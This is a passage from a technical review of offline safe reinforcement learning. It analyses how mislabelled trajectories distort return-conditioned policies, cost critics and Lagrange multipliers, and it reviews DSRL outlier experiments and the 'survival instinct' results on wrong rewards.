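Very high targets can do harm even without false labels. In a stylised example, Russo compares 99 volatile options with an average reward of 0.5 to one steady option with a reward of 0.9. Copying choices whose rewards exceeded a moderately high threshold improved the average reward considerably. Once the threshold passed a certain level, the method favoured volatile options that occasionally gave large rewards, and the average reward fell below its starting point.

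### Trajectory classification

TraC, the method in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, selects runs by recorded reward less aggressively. It ranks the apparently safe runs by reward and treats the top fraction as desirable. That fraction was 50% in the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium experiments and 25% in MetaDrive.

TraC first clones the whole dataset to obtain a reference policy, π_ref. It then scores each run by how much more likely the new policy makes the recorded actions:

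score(τ) = the sum over steps of γᵗ × b × log[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

where γ can give later steps less weight and b is a scaling constant. Training raises the scores of desirable runs and lowers those of undesirable ones. Within the desirable set, higher rewards bring higher weights, between 0.7 and 1 in the main experiments.

In the running example, the four mislabelled runs rank first among the 604 that appear safe. They make up 1.3% of the desirable set if TraC keeps the top half, and 2.6% if it keeps the top quarter. The reward weights can raise these shares to at most 1.9% and 3.7%. Asking a return-conditioned policy for a reward of 95 would concentrate it far more on the mislabelled runs.

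TraC also learns from the 396 accurately labelled hazardous runs, which have little effect on a return-conditioned policy given a low cost target. With the paper's Bullet-Safety-Gym settings, these runs have about 300 times the total weight of the four mislabelled ones, before any adjustment for reward. They should counteract the false examples if they include similar flights, but they would include none if a failed sensor had mislabelled every flight of that kind.

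Those estimates are calculations, because the published experiments used clean data. The experiments do suggest that selecting by reward raises the cost even with clean data. In both tasks where the researchers varied the size of the desirable set, keeping a larger share of the safe runs lowered the cost, though in one of them it also lowered the reward.

### Requested and achieved returns

A return-conditioned policy can also miss its targets because the dataset contains too few runs like the one requested. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this gap for CDT under ideal training with unlimited data. Their bound has the form

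requested reward − achieved reward ≤ K × d × (1/p + 2) × T²

K is a constant and T is the number of steps. The coverage p is a lower bound on the probability that the original policy produces exactly the requested reward and cost, and d is the largest probability that the reward, cost or next state at any step differs from a fixed function of the state and action. The overall bound is small when the task is nearly deterministic and the dataset contains many runs like the one requested.

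The paper gives the same bound for requested cost minus achieved cost. As written, this limits how far the achieved cost can fall below the requested cost, but safety requires a limit on how far the achieved cost can exceed the requested cost.

False labels also make the theorem misleading. No real flight in the running example achieves (95, 5), so its true coverage is zero and the theorem does not apply, but its coverage appears to be 0.4% in the record. The labels also violate the assumption that the task is deterministic, because the same flight can have a high recorded cost in one run and a low one in another. If an engineer makes that assumption anyway, d = 0 and the theorem seems to guarantee the requested reward. Treating a 1% chance of a false label as randomness gives d = 0.01, and the bound for a 200-step run with K = 1 is about 100,000. This bound is useless because the theorem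 assumes rewards of at most 1 per step, so no run can earn more than 200.

Bai and colleagues respond to low coverage with a method called RCDT, which gives each run a weight of

exp(a × R(τ)) × sigmoid(g × (c_lim − C(τ)))

The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1, c_lim is a reference cost, and a and g control how strongly reward and cost affect the weight. This weighting helps if good runs are rare but correctly labelled, but it strengthens the error if bad runs are labelled as good. With illustrative values of a = g = 0.1 and c_lim = 10, changing a run's label from reward 85 and cost 60 to reward 95 and cost 5 increases its weight about 250-fold. RCDT also trains reward and cost critics, which learn from the same labels.

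The paper's experiments tested coverage without false labels by removing the 40% of runs with the highest rewards from five speed-limited locomotion datasets. CDT's normalised cost rose in four of the datasets and exceeded the limit in one, HalfCheetah, where it rose from 0.04 to 1.64. RCDT's cost on HalfCheetah rose from 0.08 to 0.75. Scarce high-reward examples can therefore make a return-conditioned policy unsafe even when every label is correct.

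## How false labels distort value estimates and safety penalties

A return-conditioned policy copies the runs whose labels match the requested return. Critic methods average over the data, so correct records of the same behaviour dilute a false one. However, averaging also lets a false label change the value estimates for correctly labelled runs.

### Fitting the critics

Let Q_r(s, a) be the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and Q_c(s, a) the expected future cost. The data contain only single steps, so training builds these totals from one another. For a recorded step that leads from s to s′ with reward r and cost c, the targets are

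y_r = r + γ Q_r(s′, a′)  and  y_c = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′, and the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. Targets computed this way are called Bellman targets, and using one estimate to compute another is called bootstrapping. Training adjusts the cost critic to reduce the average of (Q_c(s, a) − y_c)² over the data, and adjusts the reward critic in the same way.

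The policy step then looks for actions that maximise

Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Its standard update, as given by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, is

λ ← max(0, λ + k × (J − κ))

where J is the policy's cost and k is a step size. Stooke and colleagues measure J from fresh runs, which would expose a cost critic that was too optimistic. An offline learner has to use its own estimate of J, so the recorded costs determine both the penalty on an action and the weight of that penalty.

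The examples below use γ = 1, which puts Q_c on the same scale as the cost return. With a smaller γ, an engineer has to convert κ to the discounted scale.

### Ten visits to one action

Suppose ten flights in a dataset take the same action in the same state. Each has a true cost return of 12 from that point, and κ is 10. If two of the ten records read 0, the cost critic looks for the value q that minimises

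8(q − 12)² + 2q²

The answer is the mean, 9.6, so the action passes as safe. With only one false record the mean would be 10.8 and the action would fail. (Minimising absolute errors would give the median, which is still 12.)

The false estimate also changes the multiplier λ. If the policy always takes this action and k = 0.1, a correct estimate of 12 raises λ by 0.2 at each update. An estimate of 9.6 lowers it by 0.04, so λ falls from 1 to 0 in 25 updates. If the same two flights also have a recorded reward of 95 instead of their true 85, the reward critic's estimate rises from 85 to 87. The policy is then trained on an inflated reward for the action, with no penalty once λ reaches 0.

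The multiplier λ may not stay at zero. Without a penalty, the policy can move to more dangerous actions until its estimated cost exceeds the limit of 10, and then λ rises again. If a fifth of the records of every hazardous action list a cost of 0, an estimated cost of 10 corresponds to a true cost of 12.5. Training can therefore settle where the estimated cost equals the limit but the true cost is 25% over it.

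A single λ applies to the whole policy, so false labels in one place weaken the penalty everywhere. Suppose half of a car's runs start in town and half on a motorway, and the true cost is 12 in both. If the town estimate is correct but the motorway estimate is 6, the average is 9 and λ falls. The penalty for dangerous driving in town then shrinks, even though every label there is correct. Hu and colleagues cite this sensitivity to biased cost estimates as a reason to avoid learned multipliers offline.

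### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Suppose the ten visits are cars taking a bend at speed. An eleventh car reaches the bend from a side road and brakes, and all its labels are correct. The cost target for its last step on the side road uses the action the current policy would take at the bend, which may differ from what this car did. If the policy now takes the bend at speed, that target is 9.6 instead of 12. The estimates for the side road then include the underestimated cost and the reward for speeding.

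The error spreads to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 2.4 at the bend leads to an underestimate of about 1.45 fifty steps earlier.

The ability to combine parts of different runs, called stitching, is a major attraction of critic methods. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) aims to join pieces of safe and unsafe runs into a policy that earns more reward within the limit. When labels are false, stitching can also lead the agent into a mislabelled stretch of road from places where no mislabelled run began.

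Bootstrapping can also partly correct a false record. Suppose a car breaks a rule on 12 consecutive steps, at a true cost of 1 per step, but its record shows no violations. No other car in the data shares its first two steps, but on the remaining ten it drives the same way as nine correctly labelled cars. The average cost on each shared step is 0.9, so the estimate at the start of the run is 9, which is much closer to the true total of 12 than the recorded total of zero is.

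Averaging also helps prevent lucky outcomes from inflating value estimates. In the gambling task that Paster and colleagues describe, a critic would value the losing gamble at its average return of −2.5, well below the certain payment of 1.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for the world the dataset implies, in which each transition is as likely as its frequency in the data. The result concerns missing or unrepresentative transitions, but similar reasoning applies to labels and shows the limits of averaging. A critic trained on the ten visits learns values for a world where the action carries no penalty one time in five, and further training only brings its estimates closer to those values.

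### Why cost errors matter more than reward errors

A reward critic mainly needs to rank actions correctly. If three actions have reward values of 60, 70 and 90, adding 20 to each leaves the third one best. But training compares the cost estimate with a fixed threshold. If the true costs are 5, 12 and 60, subtracting 3 from each preserves their order but brings the second action under a threshold of 10. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) also notes that reward errors may be tolerable if the order is preserved, while the constraint depends on the cost estimate itself.

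Scaling errors affect rewards and costs differently. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, because the Lagrange multiplier on cost can grow by the same factor. But dividing every cost by ten while keeping the cost limit κ at 10 would permit a true cost of 100.

Liu and colleagues observe in their benchmark paper that small biases in value estimates rarely matter in ordinary offline learning. When there is a safety threshold, however, underestimating cost can make the penalty negligible, and overestimating it can make the policy too cautious.

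Cost estimates can be too low even when every label is correct. Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, methods using a plain cost estimate violated the limit badly. Only a version that constrained an upper bound on the cost generally met it. Some of the violation came from staying close to an unsafe policy, so the experiment does not isolate estimation error. It still suggests that there is little room for the added error from false labels.

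The asymmetry is weaker for mislabelled trajectories than for uniform errors, because mislabelling inflates the rewards of hazardous runs alone. Suppose slow flight earns 70 and fast flight 65. If two of ten fast flights are labelled 95, the estimate for fast flight rises to 71 and it appears better than slow flight. With accurate costs, the multiplier could still rise until the policy gave up fast flight. In a tempting dataset, the hazardous action already earns the most, so a false cost alone is enough to stop the penalty from restraining the policy.

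### BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced BCQ, which trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. BCQ draws several candidates, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Xu and colleagues added a cost critic and a multiplier to make BCQ-Lag, which they used as a baseline.

BCQ's generative model does not use reward or cost labels, so false labels affect only the choice among its candidate actions. Their effect therefore depends on the number of candidates. With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ resembles behaviour cloning. If 40% of the recorded actions in a state are fast flight, a single candidate is fast 40% of the time. With ten independent candidates, at least one is fast 99.4% of the time, so a critic that overrates fast flight can nearly always lead BCQ to select it.

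BCQ also trains two reward critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate. This helps where data are sparse and the critics disagree, but it does little about a false label that both critics have fitted.

The DSRL version of BCQ-Lag uses a multiplier developed by Stooke and colleagues, which also reacts to the current size of a violation and to how fast the cost is rising. This reduces the swings in cost that a simple multiplier produces. But offline, all these signals come from the same cost estimate, so a faster response does not help if that estimate is too low.

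BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits how far the learned policy's distribution of actions can depart from the data. BEAR-Lag adds a limit on cost, so it has one multiplier for cost and another for this departure. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the two multipliers rose in turn, each pushing the policy towards its own constraint, and the reward had little influence. The two constraints conflict when the data contain unsafe actions. If false labels hide those actions, a policy that copies them can appear to satisfy both constraints.

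### CPQ

CPQ replaces the cost multiplier with a gate. An action whose estimated cost is at most κ keeps its full reward value, and any other action counts as zero. The policy maximises

1[Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ] × Q_r(s, a)

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The same gate applies to the future value in the reward critic's target. In the ten-visit example, one false record gives an estimated cost of 10.8 and the action is worth nothing. A second brings the estimate to 9.6, and the action gets its full reward, which then flows back to earlier states.

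CPQ has no shared cost multiplier, so underestimating cost on the motorway cannot directly weaken a penalty in town. However, a small error in estimated cost near the threshold can switch a penalty fully on or off.

CPQ also raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, aiming for about 1.5 times the threshold κ. With κ = 10, a safe action that the data barely cover might have an estimated cost of 15, while a familiar hazardous action with false labels has 9.6. The penalty depends on how closely an action resembles the data, so a mislabelled action that resembles them closely may avoid it.

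### COptiDICE

COptiDICE gives each recorded step a weight w, which estimates how much more often the desired policy would visit that state and action than the dataset does. It extends an earlier method called OptiDICE, which has no cost constraint and whose derivation appears in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The weight depends on an advantage,

e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

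where ν is a learned state value. For one simple choice of the penalty on leaving the data, w = max(0, 1 + e/β), with β setting the strength of the pessimism.

In this calculation, a false cost distorts both the step's weight and the estimate of the policy's cost. Take λ = 2, β = 1 and a step with a reward of 1, and suppose the two state values cancel. If the recorded cost is 1, then e = −1 and the step has a weight of 0. If the cost is wrongly recorded as 0, then e = 1 and the weight is 2. The method then averages w × c over the data to estimate the policy's cost. The mislabelled step contributes 2 × 0 when it should contribute 2 × 1, so the multiplier does not increase in response to the extra danger. Finally, the policy clones the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

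The full method constrains an upper bound on cost. To find this bound, it reweights the data to make the estimated cost as high as possible, within a limit on how far the new weights depart from the originals. Lee and colleagues designed this for errors caused by limited data, but it can sometimes offset false labels. In the ten-visit example, raising the combined weight of the eight correct records from 80% to 83.3% brings the estimate back to 10. This is a tiny change, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the method's measure of departure) of about 0.004, if we ignore the method's other condition that the reweighted data remain consistent from step to step. But if all ten records list a cost of 0, no reweighting can raise the estimate above 0.

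### QPT

QPT, a September 2026 design by Hu and colleagues, trains a transformer to predict actions from requested rewards and costs, with extra loss terms that favour a high Q_r and a low Q_c. When the agent acts, the transformer proposes several actions. QPT discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance, then takes the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest.

QPT has no learned multiplier that false labels could distort. It also divides the cost term by the average size of the cost estimates, so halving every recorded cost would leave the strength of that term unchanged. However, when choosing an action, QPT still compares a cost estimate with a fixed allowance, so the same halving would let through actions with twice the intended cost.

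Other routes remain. The requested returns come from recorded labels, and QPT borrows CDT's augmentation, which copies the apparently best safe run. Its critics add two further sources of underestimation:

- QPT trains two cost critics and uses the lower estimate in each target. If they estimate 9 and 11, the target uses 9. Xu and colleagues took the lower of two reward estimates but deliberately avoided doing this for cost, because it tends to underestimate danger.
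- Its targets add up several recorded steps before using an estimate. For the car with 12 unrecorded violations, a target that looked ten steps ahead would give a starting cost of 1.8, compared with 9 for one-step targets, because it would use more of the car's own false labels.

Hu and colleagues' experiments with clean data show how much QPT can depend on its cost critic. On a hopping-robot task with a speed limit, the transformer with augmentation had a normalised cost of 0.65. Adding the reward critic's loss term raised this to 0.99, just within the cost limit, and adding the cost critic's term as well lowered it to 0.51. A cost critic trained on false labels might not reduce the cost in this way.

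### Where the chain can break

The simplest protection is a large number of correct records of the same action. If a hazardous action has a true cost of C and its false records read 0, the estimate falls to the threshold when the false share reaches (C − κ)/C. For κ = 10:

| True cost of the action | False share needed to pass as safe |
|---|---|
| 11 | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 60 | 83.3% |

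False labels therefore distort a critic's value estimates most easily for actions slightly over the limit. The four false labels in the running example would have little effect if all 400 hazardous flights shared the same states and actions.

In practice, datasets record some actions more often than others. If each record has an independent 1% chance of being false, an action with ten records and a true cost of 12 has only a 0.4% chance of passing as safe. But with 100 such actions in the dataset, there is a 35% chance that at least one will pass, and the policy will tend to choose it if its reward is high. If the chance of a false record is 10%, a single action has a 26% chance of passing. A failed sensor is worse because it can make every record of an action false.

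A strong penalty on unfamiliar actions helps when the dangerous action is rare. If only two of 1,000 runs through a state speed up, BCQ will rarely propose speeding up and CPQ may raise the estimated cost of doing so, however those runs are labelled.

An error that is only in a run's stored total does not directly distort the critics' estimates, because critics learn from individual steps. If a car has 12 correctly labelled violations, its estimated cost is still 12 even when a summary file lists the total as 0. This protection does not apply to the DSRL noise filter, which changes the steps themselves. In other datasets, a false total could still do harm if someone used it to choose the critics' training runs.

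## When false labels do harm in experiments, and when they do not

In theory, a few false labels can make an agent unsafe, but enough correct records can dilute them. Experiments support both predictions. In the DSRL benchmark, one learner earned less reward and behaved less safely as the outlier rate rose. In other experiments, many agents performed well even though every reward in their training data was wrong. The most likely reason for the difference is how much bad behaviour the data contained.

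### The DSRL outlier test

Liu and colleagues trained seven learners on DSRL data at outlier rates of 0, 1, 5 and 10%. BC-All clones every run, and BC-Safe clones only runs recorded as safe. The other five were CDT, BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE. The researchers averaged the scores over the tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and reported none for the MetaDrive driving tasks.

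The clearest finding is that CPQ's reward fell substantially and its cost rose on Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues write that "several algorithms" got drastically worse, but they name only this case. They plot the results without a table, so readers can only estimate the size of the effect. The plot in the 2024 journal version is the one to use, because Liu and colleagues corrected the main figure of their first preprint in that preprint's appendix.

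CPQ may have lost reward because the noise filter assigns high rewards to runs that may not have earned them. If a hazardous run really earned 30 but is recorded as earning 95, an agent that copies it accepts the danger and gets little in return. An agent that had learned to take profitable risks would have gained reward along with cost, as agents tend to do on tempting datasets. Unstable training or CPQ's all-or-nothing cost gate could also explain the loss, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

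BC-All is a useful control because it ignores the labels. False labels should not affect it, as long as the filter does not change the states and actions. Any change in its scores as the outlier rate rises therefore shows how much the results vary by chance.

### Most learners were unsafe to begin with

The journal version gives exact scores for clean data. The table shows the averages for the two suites. A normalised cost above 1 is unsafe.

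| Learner | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward | Bullet-Safety-Gym cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 | 3.29 | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 | 2.70 | 0.48 | 3.80 |
| CPQ | 0.27 | 2.79 | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 | 2.65 | 0.55 | 2.55 |

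Only BC-Safe was safe on average in either suite. CPQ had the lowest reward in both, and its cost on Safety-Gymnasium was already nearly three times the permitted limit. The outlier test therefore shows that false labels made an unsafe learner worse. It provides much less evidence about whether they would make a safe learner unsafe, which is what an engineer would most want to know.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Normalised cost has no upper limit, so a few tasks can dominate the average. CPQ's clean costs on Safety-Gymnasium ranged from 0 to 12.51, and it was safe on seven of the 21 tasks. Two tasks in which a simulated car has to press buttons account for 38% of its total cost, and without them its average would be 1.92. If false labels raised the cost on the worse of these two tasks by half and changed nothing else, the average across all 21 tasks would rise by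 0.3.

Even at an outlier rate of zero, the Goal, Button and Push datasets contain some misleading runs, whose good results were real but lucky. CDT's average cost was 1.18 on those 12 tasks, compared with 0.41 on the five tasks with a speed limit. Liu and colleagues link CDT's difficulties in this suite to randomness. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CDT's average cost was even higher, at 1.50, on the four Circle tasks, where they do not single out randomness as a problem.

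### How far to trust the test

CPQ's results vary considerably between studies even without false labels. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with CPQ and CDT on clean DSRL data. On Car-Circle, CPQ had a normalised cost of 1.22 in *GAS* and 0.33 in the original benchmark, while CDT had 0.97 and 0.95. The cost thresholds differed slightly, but for a policy with a fixed cost return that would change the score by only about 5%. The rest must come from differences in implementation, settings or chance. A rise in CPQ's cost is therefore informative only when compared with a clean baseline from the same study, preferably with more than the benchmark's three random seeds.

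When Liu and colleagues varied the number of trajectories in the dataset, the safety of CPQ and BCQ-Lag changed noticeably, while CDT still performed well with sparse data. CPQ's sensitivity to outliers may therefore partly reflect a general sensitivity to changes in the dataset.

The results are probably better than an engineer would get in practice, because Liu and colleagues tuned each learner's settings by running policies in the simulator. Their stated aim was to test the learners' maximum capabilities. An engineer with only a faulty record would have to compare settings using the same false labels, and might choose the settings that fit those labels best. The benchmark paper does not specify whether the researchers retuned the learners at each outlier rate, or whether CDT had either of its defences against outliers switched on.

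The faults are also synthetic, so the test gives little evidence about a broken sensor that mislabels every run of a certain kind.

### Outlier sensitivity as a criterion

Liu and colleagues propose four criteria for judging a learner, in order of importance: safety, reward, generalisation to conditions missing from the data, and outlier sensitivity. Outlier sensitivity is a learner's ability to stay safe when the data include runs with abnormally high rewards and low costs. The benchmark concentrates on safety and reward, and supplies the filters so that other researchers can test the other two.

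They define no score for outlier sensitivity. The obvious choice would be the change in cost between clean data and data with a given outlier rate, but researchers would need to report it with the reward and the cost itself. The change alone could make a learner that does almost nothing look good. On the MetaDrive tasks, for example, CPQ had an average cost of 0.06 and a reward of −0.06, and a policy that barely drives might stay safe at any outlier rate.

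Ranking outlier sensitivity last is reasonable for simulated data, where the labels are reliable, but harder to defend for real records. A learner can meet the safety criterion on clean data and fail it on data from the same task that contains a few faults, so on real data safety and outlier sensitivity are not separate criteria.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels far more drastically, replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, including agents trained on true rewards and trial runs for choosing settings. They used two provably pessimistic algorithms (ATAC and PSPI), two popular offline methods (IQL and CQL), and the decision transformer.

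Half of the 30 main datasets came from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, and involved three simulated robots learning to run. The table shows ATAC's scores on six of them, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The "medium" data come from a mediocre policy, the "medium-replay" data from many policies, and the "medium-expert" data from a mediocre policy and an expert.

| Dataset | Recorded runs | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
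|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

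On the medium hopper data, all three kinds of wrong reward produced better policies than the true reward. The hopper is a one-legged robot, and a run ends early if it falls. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. Agents trained on wrong rewards lasted at least 997 steps, even though the negated reward penalises the robot for staying upright.

The effect also appeared in some robot-arm tasks. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and between 83% and 92% of the time with wrong rewards, while cloning succeeded 58% of the time.

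Other learners were less robust. On the medium walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and at most 14.5 with wrong ones. IQL's score fell from 61.0 to 16.5 or less when it was trained with wrong rewards on the medium-replay hopper data.

The labels barely affected the decision transformer, whose score on the medium hopper data stayed between 62.4 and 63.5 whichever rewards were used. Li and colleagues set its target return to a value drawn from the top tenth of those recorded. With negated rewards, these are the runs that truly earned the least, yet the model still scored 62.6. The target return evidently had little influence in this task, so a false one could do little harm. This may not hold for CDT, which has to respond to its cost target for one model to serve several thresholds.

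Two features of the experiments gave the agents some help. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and type of reward, and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. Before training on wrong rewards for hopper and walker2d, they also deleted the steps in which the robot fell. Deleting these steps made little difference to ATAC and PSPI when the rewards were correct, but it meant that the agents trained on wrong rewards never had to learn from a recorded fall.

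### Why a wrong reward can be harmless

Li and colleagues explain the results with a theorem that has three main conditions.

An agent that stays close to the data cannot perform as well as the best policy unless the data covers the states and actions that policy would visit.

The learner must also be sufficiently pessimistic. It then avoids unfamiliar actions, as well as familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states later. Li and colleagues prove that such a learner approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody has specified a constraint:

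maximise the expected recorded reward, subject to E[c_data] = 0

Here c_data counts the state-action pairs in a run that never occur in the dataset, with later ones discounted, so the constraint requires a policy to stay within the data. Li and colleagues call the tendency to do this the survival instinct. Cloning lacks it, because a cloned policy can copy a familiar action that leads to a dead end.

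Finally, the data must have a positive bias, meaning that staying within them leads to good behaviour. Li and colleagues measure this bias by considering every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for any of the wrong rewards under consideration. If the worst of these policies falls short of the best true return by ε, the bias is 1/ε, so a smaller shortfall means a stronger bias.

If all three conditions hold, the learned policy earns close to the best true return and rarely leaves the data. This holds even if the recorded reward is wrong, because pessimism rules out policies that leave the data and the positive bias ensures the remaining policies are good.

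For example, in a small grid world, the agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Runs that touched the lava stopped early, while a run that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The pessimistic learner assigns low values to whatever lies beyond the end of a short run, so it prefers long runs, and the longest runs reached the key. It therefore solves the task even with zero, random or negated rewards. Cloning fails because it also copies the runs that ended badly.

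Li and colleagues call this pattern a length bias. It arises whenever somebody stops a run that is going wrong, or when failure ends the run automatically, as in the hopper task. Expert data have a positive bias because a policy can stay within the data only by acting like the expert.

They therefore call offline learning "doubly robust". It can succeed if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias, provided the learner is pessimistic enough and the data cover the best policy.

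### When the bias is missing

The same experiments include a dataset without a positive bias, the medium-expert dataset for the HalfCheetah robot. HalfCheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality. The dataset contains both mediocre and excellent runs, and an agent can stay within the data by imitating either. ATAC scored 91.5 with true rewards but between 41.0 and 46.4 with wrong ones, which is worse than the average recorded run. Li and colleagues conclude that when the data lack a positive bias, learners become sensitive to the reward, however pessimistic they are.

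The medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d are an intermediate case. They come from many policies, which gives an agent more ways to survive without performing well. Wrong rewards still produced better policies than cloning did, but much worse ones than true rewards. Negated rewards did the most damage because they rank the worst surviving policies highest, whereas a reward of zero ranks them all equally. More varied data can therefore make a learner more vulnerable to false labels, although they usually help offline learning.

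Li and colleagues suggest estimating the bias of a dataset by training agents on all three wrong rewards and taking the lowest true score:

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score)

If an agent with wrong rewards matches or exceeds the best possible score, the estimate is infinite. With the best possible score set at 100, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah data. The method requires a simulator or some other way to measure true performance.

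An engineer could adapt the idea to safety by setting every recorded cost to zero, training an agent, and measuring its true cost. If the agent is still safe, the rest of the data is enough to make it avoid danger, and a few false costs probably do little harm. If it is unsafe, safety depends on the cost labels.

Existing results suggest that DSRL data would usually fail such a check. BC-All, which does not use the labels, had an average cost of more than three times the limit in both suites. This evidence is only indirect, since cloning lacks the survival instinct. BCQ is a better test because it is pessimistic and ignores cost. In the 2023 CDT paper, BCQ's average cost on Drone-Run and Ant-Run was far above the limit. It fell below the limit once the researchers removed the hazardous high-reward runs, as one would expect from the survival instinct.

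### A safe-learning test of the survival instinct

The theorem also implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will visit only safe states with high probability. The learner doesn't need a cost critic or a penalty for danger.

Li and colleagues tested this on 16 Safety-Gymnasium datasets from DSRL. They removed every step with a recorded cost above zero, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data with the true rewards. For comparison, they took the best result on each task from the specialised methods in the benchmark, excluding cloning.

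ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six, compared with seven for the best specialised methods, even though neither ATAC nor PSPI has an explicit safety constraint. However, both did poorly on the four Circle tasks, where ATAC's normalised cost ranged from 2.79 to 5.96. The specialised methods also did poorly on these tasks, but less severely.

The researchers used accurate costs to decide what to remove, so this experiment does not show that an agent stays safe when the cost labels are false. Suppose ten cars speed through the same bend and each truly incurs a cost. With accurate labels, the filter deletes all ten steps. The data then contain no examples of speeding through the bend, so a pessimistic agent avoids it.

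If a fault has erased the cost from two of the records, the filter deletes the eight correct records and keeps the two false ones. A cost critic trained on all ten would at least average the false records with the correct ones. After filtering, the data contain no evidence that speeding at the bend is dangerous, so it looks like a familiar, safe action. A strongly pessimistic learner might still avoid it because only two records show it, but a high recorded reward would make that less likely.

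### Reconciling the two results

Positive bias is the condition that fails when hazardous runs carry false labels. The labels need not affect coverage, since the good runs remain in the data, and they do not make the learner less pessimistic. In Drone-Run, flying through a boundary incurs a cost but does not end the run, so a hazardous flight need not be shorter than a safe one. If 40% of the recorded flights are fast and dangerous, an agent can fly dangerously without leaving the data. The survival instinct does not prevent this, so the agent has to rely on the labels to choose between safe and dangerous flight.

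The direction of the error matters as well. Zero and random rewards contain no information about which runs are dangerous. The DSRL filter changes far fewer labels, but every change makes a hazardous run look attractive. Its effect is closer to negating the rewards in a small part of the data.

A dataset with an outlier rate of 10% still has correct labels on 90% of its hazardous runs, which may make the false labels less harmful to learners that average over similar runs.

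This account is partly extrapolation. The theorem concerns wrong rewards, but the DSRL filter also changes costs. Li and colleagues did not combine false labels with a cost limit, and Liu and colleagues varied the outlier rate but not the share of hazardous runs. An experiment that varied both the rate and the share would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, an outlier rate of 10% should do little harm when hazardous runs are rare or end early, and much more when they are common and run to full length.

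### Newer methods on clean data

Several recent methods have good reported results on DSRL, but mostly on clean data. QPT, RCDT and TraC were all tested with accurate labels, so their scores don't show how the methods would respond to mislabelled trajectories.

The main experiments on GAS also use the DSRL data as provided. GAS learns what reward and cost are achievable from each state, then trains a policy to reach those goals. With cost thresholds at 10, 20 and 30% of each task's maximum cost, its average normalised cost on Bullet-Safety-Gym was 0.67, compared with 1.12 for CDT and 1.42 for CPQ. Its reward was about the same as CDT's.

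Liu, Li and colleagues point out that taking the highest recorded return as the achievable goal would let rare lucky transitions inflate it. GAS instead uses an expectile, a weighted average that gives more weight to values above it than to values below it. An expectile level of 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, and a level close to 1 gives nearly the maximum.

Suppose the recorded rewards for similar behaviour are all 65, except for one false record of 95. The table shows the resulting goal if the false record is one of 10 records or one of 100.

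| Expectile level | One false record in 10 | One false record in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 65.3 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 67.5 |
| 0.99 | 92.5 | 80 |

A level of 0.9 protects reasonably well if false records are rare among similar ones, while a level of 0.99 protects very little. In the published experiments, GAS performed well at levels from 0.6 to 0.9 but became unsafe on Drone-Run at 0.99. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to lucky records. Their explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Drone-Run involves little randomness and its labels were correct.

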